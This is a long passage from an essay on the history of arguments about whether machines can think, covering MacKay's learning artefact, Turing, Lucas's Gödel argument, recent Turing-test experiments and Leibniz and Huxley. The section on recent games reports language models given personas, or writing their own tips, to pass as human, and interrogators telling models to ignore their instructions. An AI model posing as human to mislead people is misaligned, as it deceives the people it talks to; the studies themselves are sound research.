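To explain the idea, MacKay imagined a machine like a large typewriter that prints whole English words instead of letters. It has 5,000 keys, one for each word, and a mechanism that strikes them at random. At first it prints a meaningless jumble. The chance that three strikes in a row will produce "eaten my breakfast" is 1 in 5,000³, or 1 in 125 billion. At one strike a second, the machine would take about 4,000 years on average to print the phrase.

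MacKay's remedy was to make the chance of striking each key depend on the words the machine had just printed. After "eaten my", a word for food is much more likely to make sense than a word for something inedible. The machine would therefore look up stored information about those two words and raise the chances of the food words. The other words would become unlikely but still possible, because inedible things are sometimes eaten, as when a goat eats a hat.

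MacKay called the labour of supplying all this information "prodigious" but gave no figure. Each of the 25 million possible pairs of preceding words needs a weight for each of the 5,000 words that might follow, or 125 billion weights in all. Even at one binary digit per weight, the table would have filled the stores of more than 750,000 Manchester computers. It would also have had over twelve times as many entries as MacKay estimated there were elements in the brain.

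Two preceding words are also too few to keep a sentence coherent. The machine might print "eaten my breakfast in bed with the mayor of London bridge is falling", in which any three neighbouring words could come from a sensible sentence but the whole makes no sense. Taking account of a third preceding word would help a little, but it would raise the number of weights to 625 trillion.

MacKay used words only as an example, and said it would be much simpler to let the artefact choose among a small number of more basic symbols and build words from them. If the symbols were the 26 letters and a space, a table with a weight for each symbol after every possible pair of preceding symbols would need only 27³, or 19,683, weights. The Manchester computer could have stored these at eight binary digits each. But two letters carry much less information than two words, so this machine would mostly print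 meaningless text that looks like English.

### Learning which words make sense

MacKay also suggested that the machine might acquire the weights itself. A signal would indicate whether what it had just printed made sense, and would change the chances of its printing the same thing again. He compared this to natural selection.

MacKay did not give a rule for changing the weights, but a simple one shows how the process could work. Suppose only four words can follow "eaten my", and each starts with a weight of 1. A word's chance of being printed is its share of the total weight. After the machine prints a word, that word's weight doubles if the signal indicates success and halves if it indicates failure.

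| Word printed | Signal | breakfast | hat | quickly | Tuesday |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none yet | none | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| breakfast | success | 40% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Tuesday | failure | 44% | 22% | 22% | 11% |
| quickly | failure | 50% | 25% | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| breakfast | success | 67% | 17% | 8% | 8% |

Ashby's homeostat also kept settings that worked, but when one failed, it chose another regardless of what had happened before. MacKay's machine would build on all its earlier attempts, since each one would slightly change the probabilities of its later actions. Two identical copies would also come to behave differently. One might print "breakfast" first and the other "Tuesday", and from then on they would differ by habit as well as by chance.

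MacKay said the simplest way to provide the signals would be to sit beside the machine as one would with a child. But a teacher who judged one word a second for eight hours a day would need nearly 12,000 years to deal with each of the 125 billion weights once.

MacKay therefore added that the machine could in principle extract its own corrective signals from a large enough supply of ordinary English text, coded in a form it could use. He did not say how, but it could, for example, guess the next word of a passage and compare its guess with the actual word. If it guessed "lunch" where the text had "breakfast", it would count a sensible guess as a failure, but over many passages "lunch" would be right often enough for the machine to keep giving it considerable weight.

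A harder problem is that many sensible phrases are rare. Even a large library might not contain "eaten my porridge", and a machine with a separate weight for every sequence could not tell a sensible phrase it had never encountered from nonsense. A person could, because porridge is a food. The machine could use similar knowledge if it had a way to find classes of words, such as foods and days of the week. With its 5,000 words sorted into 100 classes, it would need only a million weights for how likely each class is to follow any two classes, and another 5,000 for the words within the classes.

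A machine can also print good English that has nothing to do with its surroundings. MacKay proposed to give the artefact information from outside as well, so that what it printed would be both meaningful and relevant. He said that this "may be seen—or at least perhaps accepted", which suggests he knew he was asking his audience to take a good deal on trust.

Language models, the programs behind today's chatbots, resemble MacKay's printer. In training, a model predicts the next word, or piece of a word, across an enormous supply of text, and the text provides the corrections. Developers usually then train it further on people's judgements of its answers, so both of MacKay's sources of correction are in use. When the model writes, it generally picks each word at random from weighted possibilities. Unlike the printer, it calculates the chances from billions of numerical weights instead of keeping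 a table of word sequences, and it can take account of many thousands of preceding words. It uses the same weights for every sentence, so it can handle phrases that weren't in its training text. It also doesn't have to produce the right word by chance before it can learn from text, because the training program works out how to change each weight to make that word more likely. Most models' weights stay fixed once people start using them, whereas MacKay's artefact would have gone on learning.

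### Recognising and naming things

A machine that sorts words or anything else into classes has to find what different cases have in common. MacKay had proposed a way to do this in the paper he read in November 1950. According to the abstract, an incoming signal's meaning would be the chance it gave to each of the artefact's possible responses. The sound of a bell might make the artefact 70 per cent likely to go to the door, 20 per cent likely to go to the telephone and 10 per cent likely to stay where it is. Two signals would then mean the same to the artefact if they gave each response the same chance.

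Some of these responses would happen inside the artefact, which would keep a representation of how things are and update it as signals came in. MacKay used this to distinguish recognising a thing from merely receiving signals from it. A camera can receive the image of a triangle without recognising it. To recognise the triangle, an artefact has to respond by making a formal copy of it, which MacKay thought was equivalent to naming it.

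Suppose a machine copies shapes by following their outlines. To trace a triangle, it makes three straight runs, turning after each, and ends where it began. A larger triangle, or one lying on its side, produces quite different signals in the machine's light cells, but the machine still makes three runs and three turns. Since this pattern stays constant while the signals vary, it can serve as the machine's name for any triangle. MacKay called what stays constant an "invariant", and thought finding and naming invariants was the whole problem of abstraction.

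The artefact could also discover invariants that nobody had pointed out to it, through a self-guiding statistical process. In the outline-following machine, a sequence of runs and turns that kept succeeding would become more likely each time, until the machine ran through it as a unit. Similarly, a word-printing machine might find that "breakfast", "lunch" and "porridge" tend to fit the same gaps, and so form a class of foods without being given a definition of food.

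MacKay thought that an artefact could even form hypotheses, by abstracting from its own acts of abstraction. For example, after naming triangles, squares and pentagons, the outline-following machine might find that the number of runs always equals the number of turns. It could then expect the same of a nine-sided shape before it had met one. The first one it met would either confirm the expectation or lead the machine to change its weights.

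MacKay said that this kind of mechanism also suggests analogues of emotional behaviour and of weighing evidence, "prejudiced or otherwise". Prejudice could arise, for example, in an artefact that gave a weight of 1,024 to running away from dogs and a weight of 1 to staying put. If its weight for running away halved with every friendly dog, it would need to meet ten of them before it was as likely to stay as to run. It might never change, because it would usually run away before finding out whether the dog was friendly.

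The artefact's choices could be sensible on average even though nobody could predict any single one. MacKay credited randomness with making its personality interesting and creative. Randomness also helps it learn. A machine that always printed the most likely word after "eaten my" would print "breakfast" every time and never learn that "porridge" also works.

MacKay's design is a sketch that leaves nearly all the engineering still to do. *Steps toward the synthetic method*, a history of early theories of thinking, treats his theory as an original version of the self-organising system, a system that develops its own order instead of receiving it from a designer. It discusses him alongside Newell and Simon, whose Logic Theorist searched for proofs with rules of thumb its programmers had given it. MacKay wanted his artefact to develop its own habits of search instead.

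### Forming a purpose

In 1952 MacKay claimed that a suitably designed artefact could form and change its own purposes, "either spontaneously or according to its experience". With this claim he directly challenged the idea of a servile mechanism. In the lecture he left the details to his other papers, but what he said about words extends naturally to goals.

An artefact can take up goals, like its other acts, with a certain probability. For example, an artefact in a room might at first be equally likely to explore, sort blocks or recharge its batteries. If it does well at sorting blocks, it becomes more likely to take up that goal, so its purposes change with experience. It might also start exploring when everything it had learned favoured sorting blocks. That change would be spontaneous, at least in the sense that nothing in its past had determined it.

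An artefact that builds descriptions out of simpler elements, as the printer builds phrases out of words, can describe far more states of affairs than any designer could think of. For example, a vocabulary of 5,000 words allows about 10³⁷ ten-word sequences, though most are gibberish. If the artefact could adopt as its goal any state it could describe, it could adopt one its designer had never thought of.

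The weak point is the signal that marks a result, such as sorted blocks, as a success. The artefact might learn to change the standard for success, but it would need a further standard to judge which changes were improvements, and eventually the series ends with one that the designer supplied. An unchosen starting point does not make the artefact servile, just as humans are not servile because they did not choose to feel hunger, but "its own purposes" can then only mean purposes it has developed from a start that somebody else gave it.

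In a letter to the Institute about the lecture, J. T. Aitken assumed that a machine able to learn from experience would be unlikely to "commit suicide" and would choose whatever was least lethal or most pleasant to itself. This doesn't follow from MacKay's design, in which an artefact learns to avoid whatever its signals mark as failure. The printer's signals indicate only whether its words make sense, so it would learn to overheat its motors if that helped it print better English.

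### Turing's child-machine

Turing had proposed a learning machine of his own at the end of his 1950 paper, partly to save work. He doubted that a machine would need more than 10⁹ binary digits of storage to play the imitation game well. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, so he calculated that sixty people could write the whole program in fifty years, if "nothing went into the waste-paper basket".

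Turing's alternative was to write a program that imitated a child's mind and then educate it. He hoped that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with rather little mechanism and lots of blank sheets. The first child-machine would probably be poor, so the experimenter would see how well it learned and then try another. Turing compared this to evolution, with the experimenter's judgement replacing natural selection. He expected it to be faster, because someone who can trace a weakness to its cause can probably think of a change that will fix it. In MacKay's design, selection works on the habits of a single machine, and nobody has to understand why a habit failed.

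Both men relied on signals of success and failure, and Turing explained why these are not enough. Each reward or punishment gives a pupil, roughly, no more information than one yes-or-no answer. Turing's example was a child who had to discover the words of the poem "Casabianca" by asking yes-or-no questions, with a blow for every "no". Finding one word among 5,000 takes twelve or thirteen answers, so a 200-word poem would take about 2,500. Turing therefore also wanted an "unemotional" channel through which the teacher could give orders in a symbolic language. MacKay's supply of English text gets round the same limit, because each word shows the machine what it should have printed.

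Turing started with the strict discipline of a computer and thought that intelligent behaviour was probably a slight departure from it, while MacKay started with disorder and tried to reduce it. But in a 1948 report, Turing had also described a machine whose habits could vary at random, with "pleasure" signals that tended to fix a habit and "pain" signals that tended to break it up.

Turing also thought it was probably wise to include a random element in a learning machine. He illustrated random search with the problem of finding a number between 50 and 200 that equals the square of the sum of its digits. One can work upwards from 51 or try numbers at random. The only answer is 81, which working upwards finds on the 31st try and random search finds after about 150 tries on average. Random search is slower here, but Turing argued that it suits problems with many solutions, and he thought there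 were probably a great many ways for a pupil to satisfy a teacher. If he was right, this also supports MacKay's choice of a random start.

Turing had already taught one child-machine a few things, but he considered his method too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a success. MacKay reported no experiment in his lecture, and he still thought the full artefact impracticable.

### Whose purposes, and whose will?

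H. Martyn Cundy, another correspondent, thought MacKay had shown very little. If we decide in advance what a machine should do to resemble a person, he wrote, of course we can imagine a machine that does it. We could, he said, record all the sense-impressions an actual person receives in a lifetime and reproduce them. He thought this would be simpler than building a goal-seeking machine and no different in principle.

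MacKay replied that behaviour includes dialogue. If Cundy asked such an artefact a question, he would be disappointed to get a recorded reply that the person it copied had once given to a different question. This is a good answer because a replayed life, like a tune on Vaucanson's barrel, suits its surroundings only as long as they repeat too.

Cundy also complained that goal-seeking machines can seek only a goal that somebody has already chosen or, if they have a random element, one of several such goals. People make the machine and determine its laws of behaviour, so any purpose it shows comes from them. MacKay's printed reply did not address this complaint directly.

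Turing had suggested an answer in 1950, when he asked how a machine can learn if its rules of operation never change. He thought the basic rules stay fixed while the machine changes lesser ones, and compared the basic rules to the Constitution of the United States. In MacKay's printer, the designer fixes the rule for altering the weights, but the weights depend on what the machine has printed and read. Turing expected that a learning machine's teacher would often be "very largely ignorant" of what was going on inside it. Cundy could still trace every purpose back to the designer, but the machine might form a purpose the designer had never thought of and would not have wanted, and that is very different from carrying out the designer's orders.

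O. R. Barclay, who spoke at the meeting, attacked MacKay's use of randomness. He thought the artefacts were really logical machines that showed "not free will but freedom from logical constraint". Someone who decides to fast departs from the usual rule of eating when hungry, but so does a machine that skips a meal whenever a die comes up six. Barclay called this freedom only one negative aspect of free will.

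He also explained why people might mistake the part of a mental activity that an artefact can reproduce for the whole. Every mental activity has some logical or non-logical content, so an artefact can always reproduce something of it, which makes the artefact seem able to do anything. But this part may be so small that nobody would recognise it as the same activity. An accurate summary of the argument in a love letter, for instance, could leave out nearly everything that made the letter a love letter.

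MacKay agreed that observable evidence cannot compel anyone to credit an artefact with free will, but said the same was true of other human beings. He also argued that artefacts could invent hypotheses and innovate spontaneously, so they were not limited to the logical side of thinking.

The comparison with other people doesn't quite answer Barclay's point, which was about what the randomness amounts to. MacKay's 1950 abstract gives a better answer, describing choices as "statistically reasonable yet individually unpredictable in principle". Chance determines only part of such a choice. After "eaten my", a well-trained printer will nearly always print a food because of what it has learned, and chance decides only which food. Barclay could fairly say that learned habits and chance still do not make a will. He would then have to explain what else a will contributes, and whether an observer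 could tell it was missing.

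## Whether a machine could meet any test of mind that can be specified

MacKay's central claim, which he made to the Victoria Institute, was that anyone who describes a test of behaviour exactly has, in principle, also described a mechanism that can pass it. The claim did not depend on any particular design for an artefact. He therefore thought it futile to defend human dignity by looking for something machines could never do.

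Under this claim, a critic who says that an artefact could never have a sense of humour has to explain what it would get wrong. If the critic can specify the failure exactly, an engineer knows what to fix; if not, MacKay would reply that the critic has not yet described a test. MacKay called his claim a "demonstrable fact" but didn't demonstrate it in the lecture. The best support for it came from work on nerve cells in the 1940s.

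### Nets of simple neurons

In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts published "A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity". They treated a nerve cell as a switch that either fires or doesn't. A cell fires if enough of its inputs fire, and the number it needs is its threshold. A cell with two inputs and a threshold of 2 fires only if both inputs do, and with a threshold of 1, it fires if either does. Some inputs are inhibitory, and a signal from any of them stops the cell from firing.

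Three cells can make an alarm ring when exactly one of two doors is open. The left door's sensor excites the first cell and the right door's sensor inhibits it. The second cell is connected the opposite way round. The third, with a threshold of 1, rings the alarm if either of the others fires. The same method works for any table of yes-or-no cases, with one cell for each case in which the answer should be yes. Kvasnička and Pospíchal (2013) state that a net of such cells can represent any Boolean function, meaning any rule that gives a yes or a no for every combination of yes-or-no inputs. However, each extra input doubles the number of cases, so thirty inputs make more than a billion.

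The historian Tara Abraham notes that the 1943 paper had conceptual links to Turing's earlier work on computing machines and influenced the mathematician John von Neumann. In a 1948 lecture, published in *The General and Logical Theory of Automata* (1963), von Neumann treated neurons as "black boxes" that give definite responses to definite stimuli, whatever is inside them. He concluded that a suitable net of neurons could do anything that people can describe completely and unambiguously in words. MacKay made nearly the same claim four years later. Von Neumann added that the net might be too big to build, and that people might be unable to describe some kinds of behaviour completely.

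### Two ways to specify a test

Specifying a test might mean listing an acceptable response to every possible input. MacKay's claim is then true of any finite test, because a machine could use the list as a look-up table, finding each input and giving the response beside it. For a conversation, each entry would have to cover everything said so far, since people answer a question differently the third time they hear it. The table would be far too long for anyone to write, for the same reason that Descartes's machine could not have an organ for every remark, but it would be finite if the test had a time limit and a maximum typing speed.

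People usually specify a test by stating what counts as success, and no machine could meet every test specified that way. One example is to say of every program whether it will halt, meaning that it eventually finishes rather than running for ever. A program could, for instance, search for positive whole numbers that satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ with n greater than 2, and stop if it found any. Pierre de Fermat wrote in about 1637 that there are none, which would mean the program never halts, but nobody proved him right until the 1990s.

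Deciding whether any given program will halt is an exact task, since every program either halts or doesn't. But Turing proved in 1936, in slightly different terms, that no machine can do it. Suppose a tester always gave the right answer. You could then write a contrary program that takes the text of any program and uses the tester to check whether that program would halt if given its own text. The contrary program runs forever if the tester's answer is yes and halts if the answer is no. When given its own text, the contrary program therefore does the opposite of what the tester predicts, so a tester that is always right cannot exist.

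The proof depends on the word "every". For any finite list of programs, some look-up table contains all the right answers, but people may have no way to tell which table it is. In 1952, either a very small machine that always prints "yes" or one that always prints "no" would have passed a test on the Fermat program alone, but nobody could prove which. So even for a finite test, specifying exactly what counts as success does not always specify a mechanism that achieves it.

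A statement of what counts as success does provide a mechanism if a machine can check whether a response is right and the number of possible responses is finite, because the machine can try them all. Someone who forgets the code for a three-digit lock can likewise open it in at most a thousand attempts. But in most tests of mind a person judges the responses, and nobody has specified how the person decides.

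MacKay was probably thinking of something closer to a list, because he wrote that engineers could remedy any deficiencies in an artefact's personality "as soon as they can be specified". On that reading his claim is right, but whoever writes the specification has to do most of the work.

### Lucas's argument from Gödel

Turing proved that no machine can tell, for every program, whether it will halt. This doesn't show that minds surpass machines, because people can't do it either. To show that, one would need to find a task that people can do and no machine can.

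The Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas thought he had found a test that no machine could meet. In *Minds, Machines and Gödel*, a paper he read in Oxford in October 1959, he relied on a theorem that the logician Kurt Gödel had published in 1931. The theorem applies to any system of axioms and rules that is strong enough for simple arithmetic and consistent, meaning that it never leads to a contradiction. Gödel showed how to write a formula in such a system that amounts to "this formula is unprovable in the system". Because the system is consistent, the formula cannot be proved within it. The formula asserts exactly this, so it is true. Lucas argued that any machine that follows definite rules corresponds to a system of this kind, and so for each machine there is a truth that it cannot produce but a person can recognise.

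Lucas agreed with much of what MacKay had said. He accepted that people could build a machine to simulate any single piece of mind-like behaviour, but he denied that one machine could simulate every piece. In the same way, for any number there is a larger one, but no number is larger than every number. If an engineer adds the missing formula to the machine's axioms, the new machine has a missing formula of its own. MacKay's method of fixing each fault as soon as somebody specifies it might therefore go on for ever without producing a faultless machine.

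The standard reply is that people can't always recognise the formula as true. Gödel's reasoning shows only that the formula is true *if* the system is consistent, and a machine can prove that much too. To know that the formula is true, a person has to know that the system is consistent, and it is hard to see how anyone could know this about a system as complicated as a model of a human mind. Lucas reports a version of this objection from the logician Hartley Rogers, as well as Putnam's suggestion that human beings are inconsistent machines.

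Lucas answered that people's contradictions are mistakes, which they withdraw when they notice them, whereas an inconsistent machine would assert anything. He added that we can resolve to be consistent. But we can resolve this and still fail, and Lucas himself mentions that the natural theory of sets, which had seemed like common sense, turned out to contain a contradiction. In 1962 the philosopher C. H. Whiteley asked him to consider the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence". Everyone else can see that it is true, but Lucas can't say so without contradicting himself, and this does not prove that they have a superior kind of mind.

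Lucas also considered a machine so complicated that it got the Gödel question right. He said that it would no longer be a machine "within the meaning of the act", and that its builders would have created a mind out of valves and relays. His conclusion is therefore partly a matter of definition, like Mays's appeal to the dictionary. It also allows for the kind of artefact MacKay had in mind, provided that the artefact is not called a machine.

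### The imitation game

Turing first described the imitation game with three people. An interrogator in a separate room puts questions to a man and a woman, known only as X and Y, who reply by teleprinter. The interrogator has to decide which is which, while the man tries to mislead him and the woman tries to help. Turing then asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's place. In most later versions, the interrogator only has to tell the human from the machine.

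The game specifies what counts as success without listing any responses. In Turing's examples, a player asked for a sonnet on the Forth Bridge declines, saying that it never could write poetry. Asked to add 34,957 and 70,764, it pauses for about thirty seconds and gives 105,621 instead of the correct 105,721. Turing did not point out the error where he gave the example, but a machine that added instantly and perfectly would reveal that it was a machine. He admitted that this might make the game unfair to machines, since a man pretending to be a computer would also do badly. He thought the unfairness wouldn't matter if a machine could win anyway.

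Turing predicted that in about fifty years, an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes of questions. This is a lower standard than the one in his original question, which was whether the machine could do as well as the man.

According to *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (2025), John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky, two founders of artificial intelligence research, took Turing's imitation game as a definition of what the field was trying to achieve and never thought of running it as a practical trial. But McCarthy saw a problem with using it to define thinking. In the preface to *Automata Studies* (1956), he and Claude Shannon wrote that a machine could in principle pass by looking up every response in a prepared dictionary. Few people would say that such a machine was thinking. Shannon and McCarthy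 suggested that a better definition would have to take account of how a machine arrives at its responses, because we distinguish someone who works out an answer from someone who has memorised it.

Mays had made a similar point in 1952. A man who picks the winner of the Derby by sticking a pin in the racing page gets the right result without exercising any judgement.

The look-up table therefore poses a problem for MacKay, because it guarantees that for any finite test, some mechanism could pass it, but is also the clearest example of a mechanism that could pass without thinking. He could reply that his claim covered tests of an artefact's "internal or external activity", so a tester could prohibit look-up tables or require the machine to fit inside a house. But then the table would no longer guarantee that any mechanism could pass, and MacKay would need another argument.

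### Elephants with wings

Mays objected to arguing from what is possible in principle. He cited Kant's view that logical possibility does not show that a thing could exist. A winged elephant may be logically possible, for example, but there may be good physical reasons why it could not exist. Mays believed that engineers were already finding a limit to the useful size of a computer, and that a machine the size of the Empire State Building, powered by Niagara Falls, might imitate the brain only in science-fiction magazines.

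Figures in von Neumann's lecture show how reasonable this was. ENIAC, an American computer of the 1940s, had about 20,000 switching elements, weighed 30 tons and used 150 kilowatts. Von Neumann, like MacKay, put the number of nerve cells in the human nervous system at about 10¹⁰. A machine built like ENIAC with that many elements would weigh 15 million tons, about as much as forty Empire State Buildings. It would use 75 million kilowatts, roughly fifteen times what the power stations at Niagara can produce today.

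This comparison leaves out speed. Von Neumann estimated that a valve in a computer could work about 2,000 times as fast as a nerve cell. If each valve could do the work of 2,000 cells in turn, the machine would need only 5 million valves. It would weigh 7,500 tons and use 37,500 kilowatts, not counting the storage to keep track of all the cells, and Mays's skyscraper might have been big enough to hold it.

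Reliability was another difficulty. Von Neumann calculated that a fast computer might perform 10¹² operations on a single problem, so the chance of a fault in any one operation had to be well below one in 10¹². He complained that logicians ignored such limits and accepted any finite number of steps, even if they would take longer than the lifetime of the stars. MacKay also set no limit on the number of steps when he claimed that a machine could "in principle" meet any specified test.

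The limits that worried Mays turned out to depend on valves, and a single large chip now has more than a hundred billion transistors. But he was right that logic alone could not show whether anyone would build a machine that could pass a test of mind, and it took experiments to find out.

### Recent games

Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, recruited 126 undergraduates and 158 people from an online research service. In each game, an interrogator exchanged typed messages with a person and a machine at the same time for up to five minutes, then said which was human. The machines included two language models, GPT-4.5 and LLaMa-3.1-405B, each in two versions. For one version, the researchers told the model little more than to convince the interrogator that it was human. For the other, they also gave it the persona of an introverted young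 person who used slang and knew internet culture. For comparison, they included GPT-4o, an older model, without a persona, and ELIZA, a 1960s program that follows simple rules.

| Machine | Interrogators chose the machine | Interrogators chose the person |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% | 27% |
| LLaMa with persona | 56% | 44% |
| LLaMa without persona | 38% | 62% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% | 64% |
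| ELIZA | 23% | 77% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 21% | 79% |

The results cover 1,023 games. With a persona, GPT-4.5 seemed human more often than the actual human beings did. Turing's forecast allowed interrogators to be right 70 per cent of the time, so even the versions without a persona met it overall, about 25 years late. (The undergraduates alone were right slightly more than 70 per cent of the time against those versions.)

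The five-minute games were short, with a median of only eight messages, so Jones and Bergen ran another 396 games of fifteen minutes each with 205 new participants. They used GPT-5 because GPT-4.5 was no longer available, and interrogators picked it as the human at least half the time.

Most interrogators made small talk or asked about feelings and opinions. The most accurate interrogators typed nonsense or told the machine to ignore its instructions, while questions about the weather or human experiences worked worst. Interrogators also did well when they chose the player who didn't know something as the human, so Turing's imagined machine, which added slowly and made mistakes, would have been well suited to this game.

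The persona doubled GPT-4.5's success, although it was only a short set of instructions, not a list of responses. Neuroscience News' *Advanced AI Passes the Turing Test for the First Time* quotes Bergen, who thought that the models could appear human-like but were less able to work out how to do so. On this view, people still had to supply part of the specification.

A later experiment in Finland casts doubt on that. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, asked ChatGPT 5.2 to write its own instructions for passing as human. It recommended incomplete sentences, small hesitations and a little inconsistency. The researchers then had 36 people question the model and another participant in Finnish, with no time limit. Of these, 17 were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided. The researchers had predicted that Finns would spot the machine, partly because everyday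 Finnish differs so much from the written language. In 23 judgements people explicitly relied on colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human, and they were right in only 2.

In the small Finnish study, about half of the people who reached a decision were right, but with so few games the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about a third to two thirds. The researchers also had the model match the length of the other player's answers, which removed one possible clue. Still, it is hard to argue that the model did well only because an expert had told it how to behave.

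Speech may be harder to imitate than typed conversation. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), people who judged spoken dialogues were right about 73 per cent of the time. Turing had the players type their answers so that tone of voice would not help the interrogator.

### Knowing a person well enough to specify one

MacKay qualified his claim. He thought it easy enough to specify an intelligent and interesting companion, even one with emotional motives, but he thought we might be unable to specify a complete human personality because, as he told Harris, analysing a personality disturbs it. If there was a barrier, he said, it lay in our knowledge of psychology, not of mechanisms.

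Von Neumann had a different reason for doubt, which he illustrated with how people recognise triangles. MacKay's outline-following machine could identify a triangle by its three straight runs and three turns. But people also recognise a triangle with curved sides, or one made of only three dots, and every new rule leaves out further cases. Von Neumann suspected that the wiring of the visual part of the brain might be the simplest description of how we see such resemblances. If the same is true of personality, a full specification of a person might be as complicated as the person's brain.

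People can also recognise things they can't specify. Many of the interrogators in Jones and Bergen's study said they could "just tell" which player was human. They were often wrong, but a person can reliably recognise a friend's voice on the telephone without being able to describe it. Someone who says a machine's jokes aren't funny may therefore have found a real fault, even if they can't tell the engineer what to change.

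MacKay's own design suggests a way round the problem, since his word-printing machine was to learn from ordinary text, as today's language models do. If an artefact can learn what its designers can't describe, their ignorance of psychology need not stop them from building it. But that ignorance would make it hard for them to know whether anything was still missing.

Passing as a particular person is harder than passing as just anyone. In *Who are you?*, Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) gave a language model ten years of one researcher's private messages and had it imitate that researcher to friends and colleagues. The interrogator chose the model in seven of ten games against a friend attempting the same imitation. When the model competed against the researcher, the interrogator chose the researcher in thirteen of twenty games. With so few games, neither result is distinguishable from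 guessing.

Other evidence is less favourable to the machines. Wellyanto and colleagues report that Peng and colleagues ran nineteen studies of "digital twins", models built from a person's answers to more than 500 questions. The twins' answers to new questions correlated at only 0.20 with the person's own, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. The games also left out much of what friends know about each other. The players discussed set problems, such as how to get a baby elephant down from a skyscraper roof, and the rules barred the human players from asking unrelated personal questions.

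## Whether behaving as if it had a mind would show that it has one

MacKay thought that an artefact could in principle pass every test of mind that anyone can specify. It might hold a conversation, change its plans and say that it was glad to see you. A critic can accept all this and still deny that the artefact has a mind. Two arguments that support the critic are much older than the electronic computer.

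### Leibniz's mill

In *Monadology*, an essay he began in 1714, Leibniz imagined a machine that could think and feel, enlarged in proportion until a visitor could walk into it as into a mill. The visitor would see parts pushing one another, but nothing that explained a perception. Leibniz concluded that we should look for perception in a simple substance, one without parts, and not in a machine.

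The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Leibniz's Philosophy of Mind* takes the point to be that the visitor could not deduce that he was inside a conscious being, however much he learned about the parts and their relations. Duncan, in *Leibniz's Mill Arguments Against Materialism*, finds two different arguments in Leibniz's writings that use a mill as an example.

In a 1702 letter to the philosopher Pierre Bayle, Leibniz criticised the materialist John Toland and defined perception as the representation of many things in one simple thing. A mirror can hold an accurate image of a room, and perhaps traces in a brain can too, but the mirror doesn't perceive the room. Mirrors, brains and mills all have parts, so they aren't simple, and by this definition none of them can perceive. As Duncan says, the definition would not have persuaded Toland, who thought that a suitably organised piece of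 matter does perceive.

The other argument is in the *New Essays*, and Duncan thinks the passage in the *Monadology* contains the same kind of argument. Leibniz held that whatever happens naturally can be explained, and that we cannot conceive how sizes, shapes and motions could combine to produce thought. He inferred that matter does not naturally think. But something can have an explanation that nobody has found yet. In 1714 people could not explain how an acorn's material makes it grow into an oak and not a beech, and the answer turned out to be chemical.

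A visitor walking through an enlarged version of Torres Quevedo's chess player would see magnets and switches but nothing that looked like a decision to give check. But if he traced the circuits, he could work out why the rook moved as it did. A defender of Leibniz can answer that playing chess consists only in moving pieces to suitable squares, which circuits can explain, whereas nobody has a comparable explanation of why any arrangement of parts should feel pain. The difference is real, and Leibniz's mill is still a good way to illustrate it.

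But the mill argument applies to brains too, since a visitor to an enlarged brain would also find only parts acting on one another. Leibniz accepted this and concluded that the mind is something other than the brain. He also allowed, in a passage that Duncan quotes, that God could combine matter with a substance that thinks by nature. So even if the argument is sound, it shows only that an artefact's wheels don't do the thinking, not that the artefact has no mind.

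### Huxley's steam-whistle

In an 1874 address in Belfast, *On the Hypothesis that Animals Are Automata, and Its History*, the English biologist Thomas Henry Huxley argued that consciousness has no effect on what a body does. If he was right, behaviour is poor evidence of consciousness.

Much of his evidence, as reprinted in *Animal Automatism and Other Essays* (1884), came from damaged nervous systems. A man with a severed spinal cord feels nothing in his legs, but they still draw up if someone tickles his feet. A frog in the same condition wipes acid off its numb side with the nearer foot, and if an experimenter holds that foot, it eventually reaches across with the other. A frog that has lost only the front part of its brain will sit still until it starves, but if you slowly turn the hand it is sitting on, it climbs carefully over the edge and settles on the other side.

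Huxley's human example was a French sergeant with a head wound, who fell into strange states lasting fifteen to thirty hours. In these states he did not react to pins or electric shocks and drank vinegar as readily as water, yet he dressed himself, smoked and once sang three songs from a roll of paper that he seemed to take for music. He also wrote a letter to his general while a doctor kept pulling away the top sheet, so that the fifth sheet had only his signature on it. He then appeared to reread that sheet, and put in corrections where the missing words would have been.

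Huxley thought the sergeant might have been entirely unconscious at these times, but admitted that nobody could prove it either way. He held that people can strictly prove the presence or absence of consciousness only in their own brain, and that we credit other people with it by analogy.

Thomas Huxley compared consciousness in animals to the steam-whistle of a locomotive, which depends on the engine but does not affect how it runs. He saw no reason to make an exception for human beings, whom he called "conscious automata." The feeling of deciding to do something, he said, is only a sign of the brain state that causes the act.

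Huxley also quoted the Genevan naturalist Charles Bonnet, who in the eighteenth century had imagined an automaton that copied everything a man does, including the internal movements that produce speech and reasoning. Bonnet suggested that if you gave this automaton a soul that watched these movements and believed it caused them, you would have made a man.

Bonnet's automaton would behave the same way with or without the soul, so nobody could tell from its behaviour whether it had one. Huxley relied on anatomy instead. He credited animals with some consciousness because they have a less developed form of the part of the brain on which human consciousness seems to depend. An artefact made of valves has no such part. Huxley did not discuss such artefacts, but someone who shared his view could watch one pass every behavioural test and still have little reason to think it felt anything.

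### James's answer

The American philosopher and psychologist William James replied in *Are We Automata?* (1879) that Huxley's reasoning could just as easily run the other way. Huxley began with a frog that behaves sensibly without consciousness and concluded that human feelings don't affect behavior either. The English writer George Henry Lewes began with the human brain, where feeling seems to guide action, and concluded that the spinal cord must feel too. James thought such arguments could counter each other forever.

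James therefore looked for indirect evidence. Consciousness seems to have evolved gradually, as useful organs do, and a thing that affects nothing cannot be useful. He also thought that a large brain needs help because very slight influences can tip it towards one action or another. Left to itself, it would behave like dice thrown on a table. Consciousness could load the dice by holding on to some possibilities and suppressing others.

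His best evidence was that harmful things usually hurt and beneficial things usually feel good. Burns, hunger and suffocation are unpleasant, while food and rest are pleasant when we need them. Natural selection can explain this if feelings influence behaviour, because an animal that enjoyed suffocating would put its head under water and drown within four or five minutes. But if feelings have no effect on behaviour, selection could not remove the unsuitable ones, and burning could just as easily feel pleasant.

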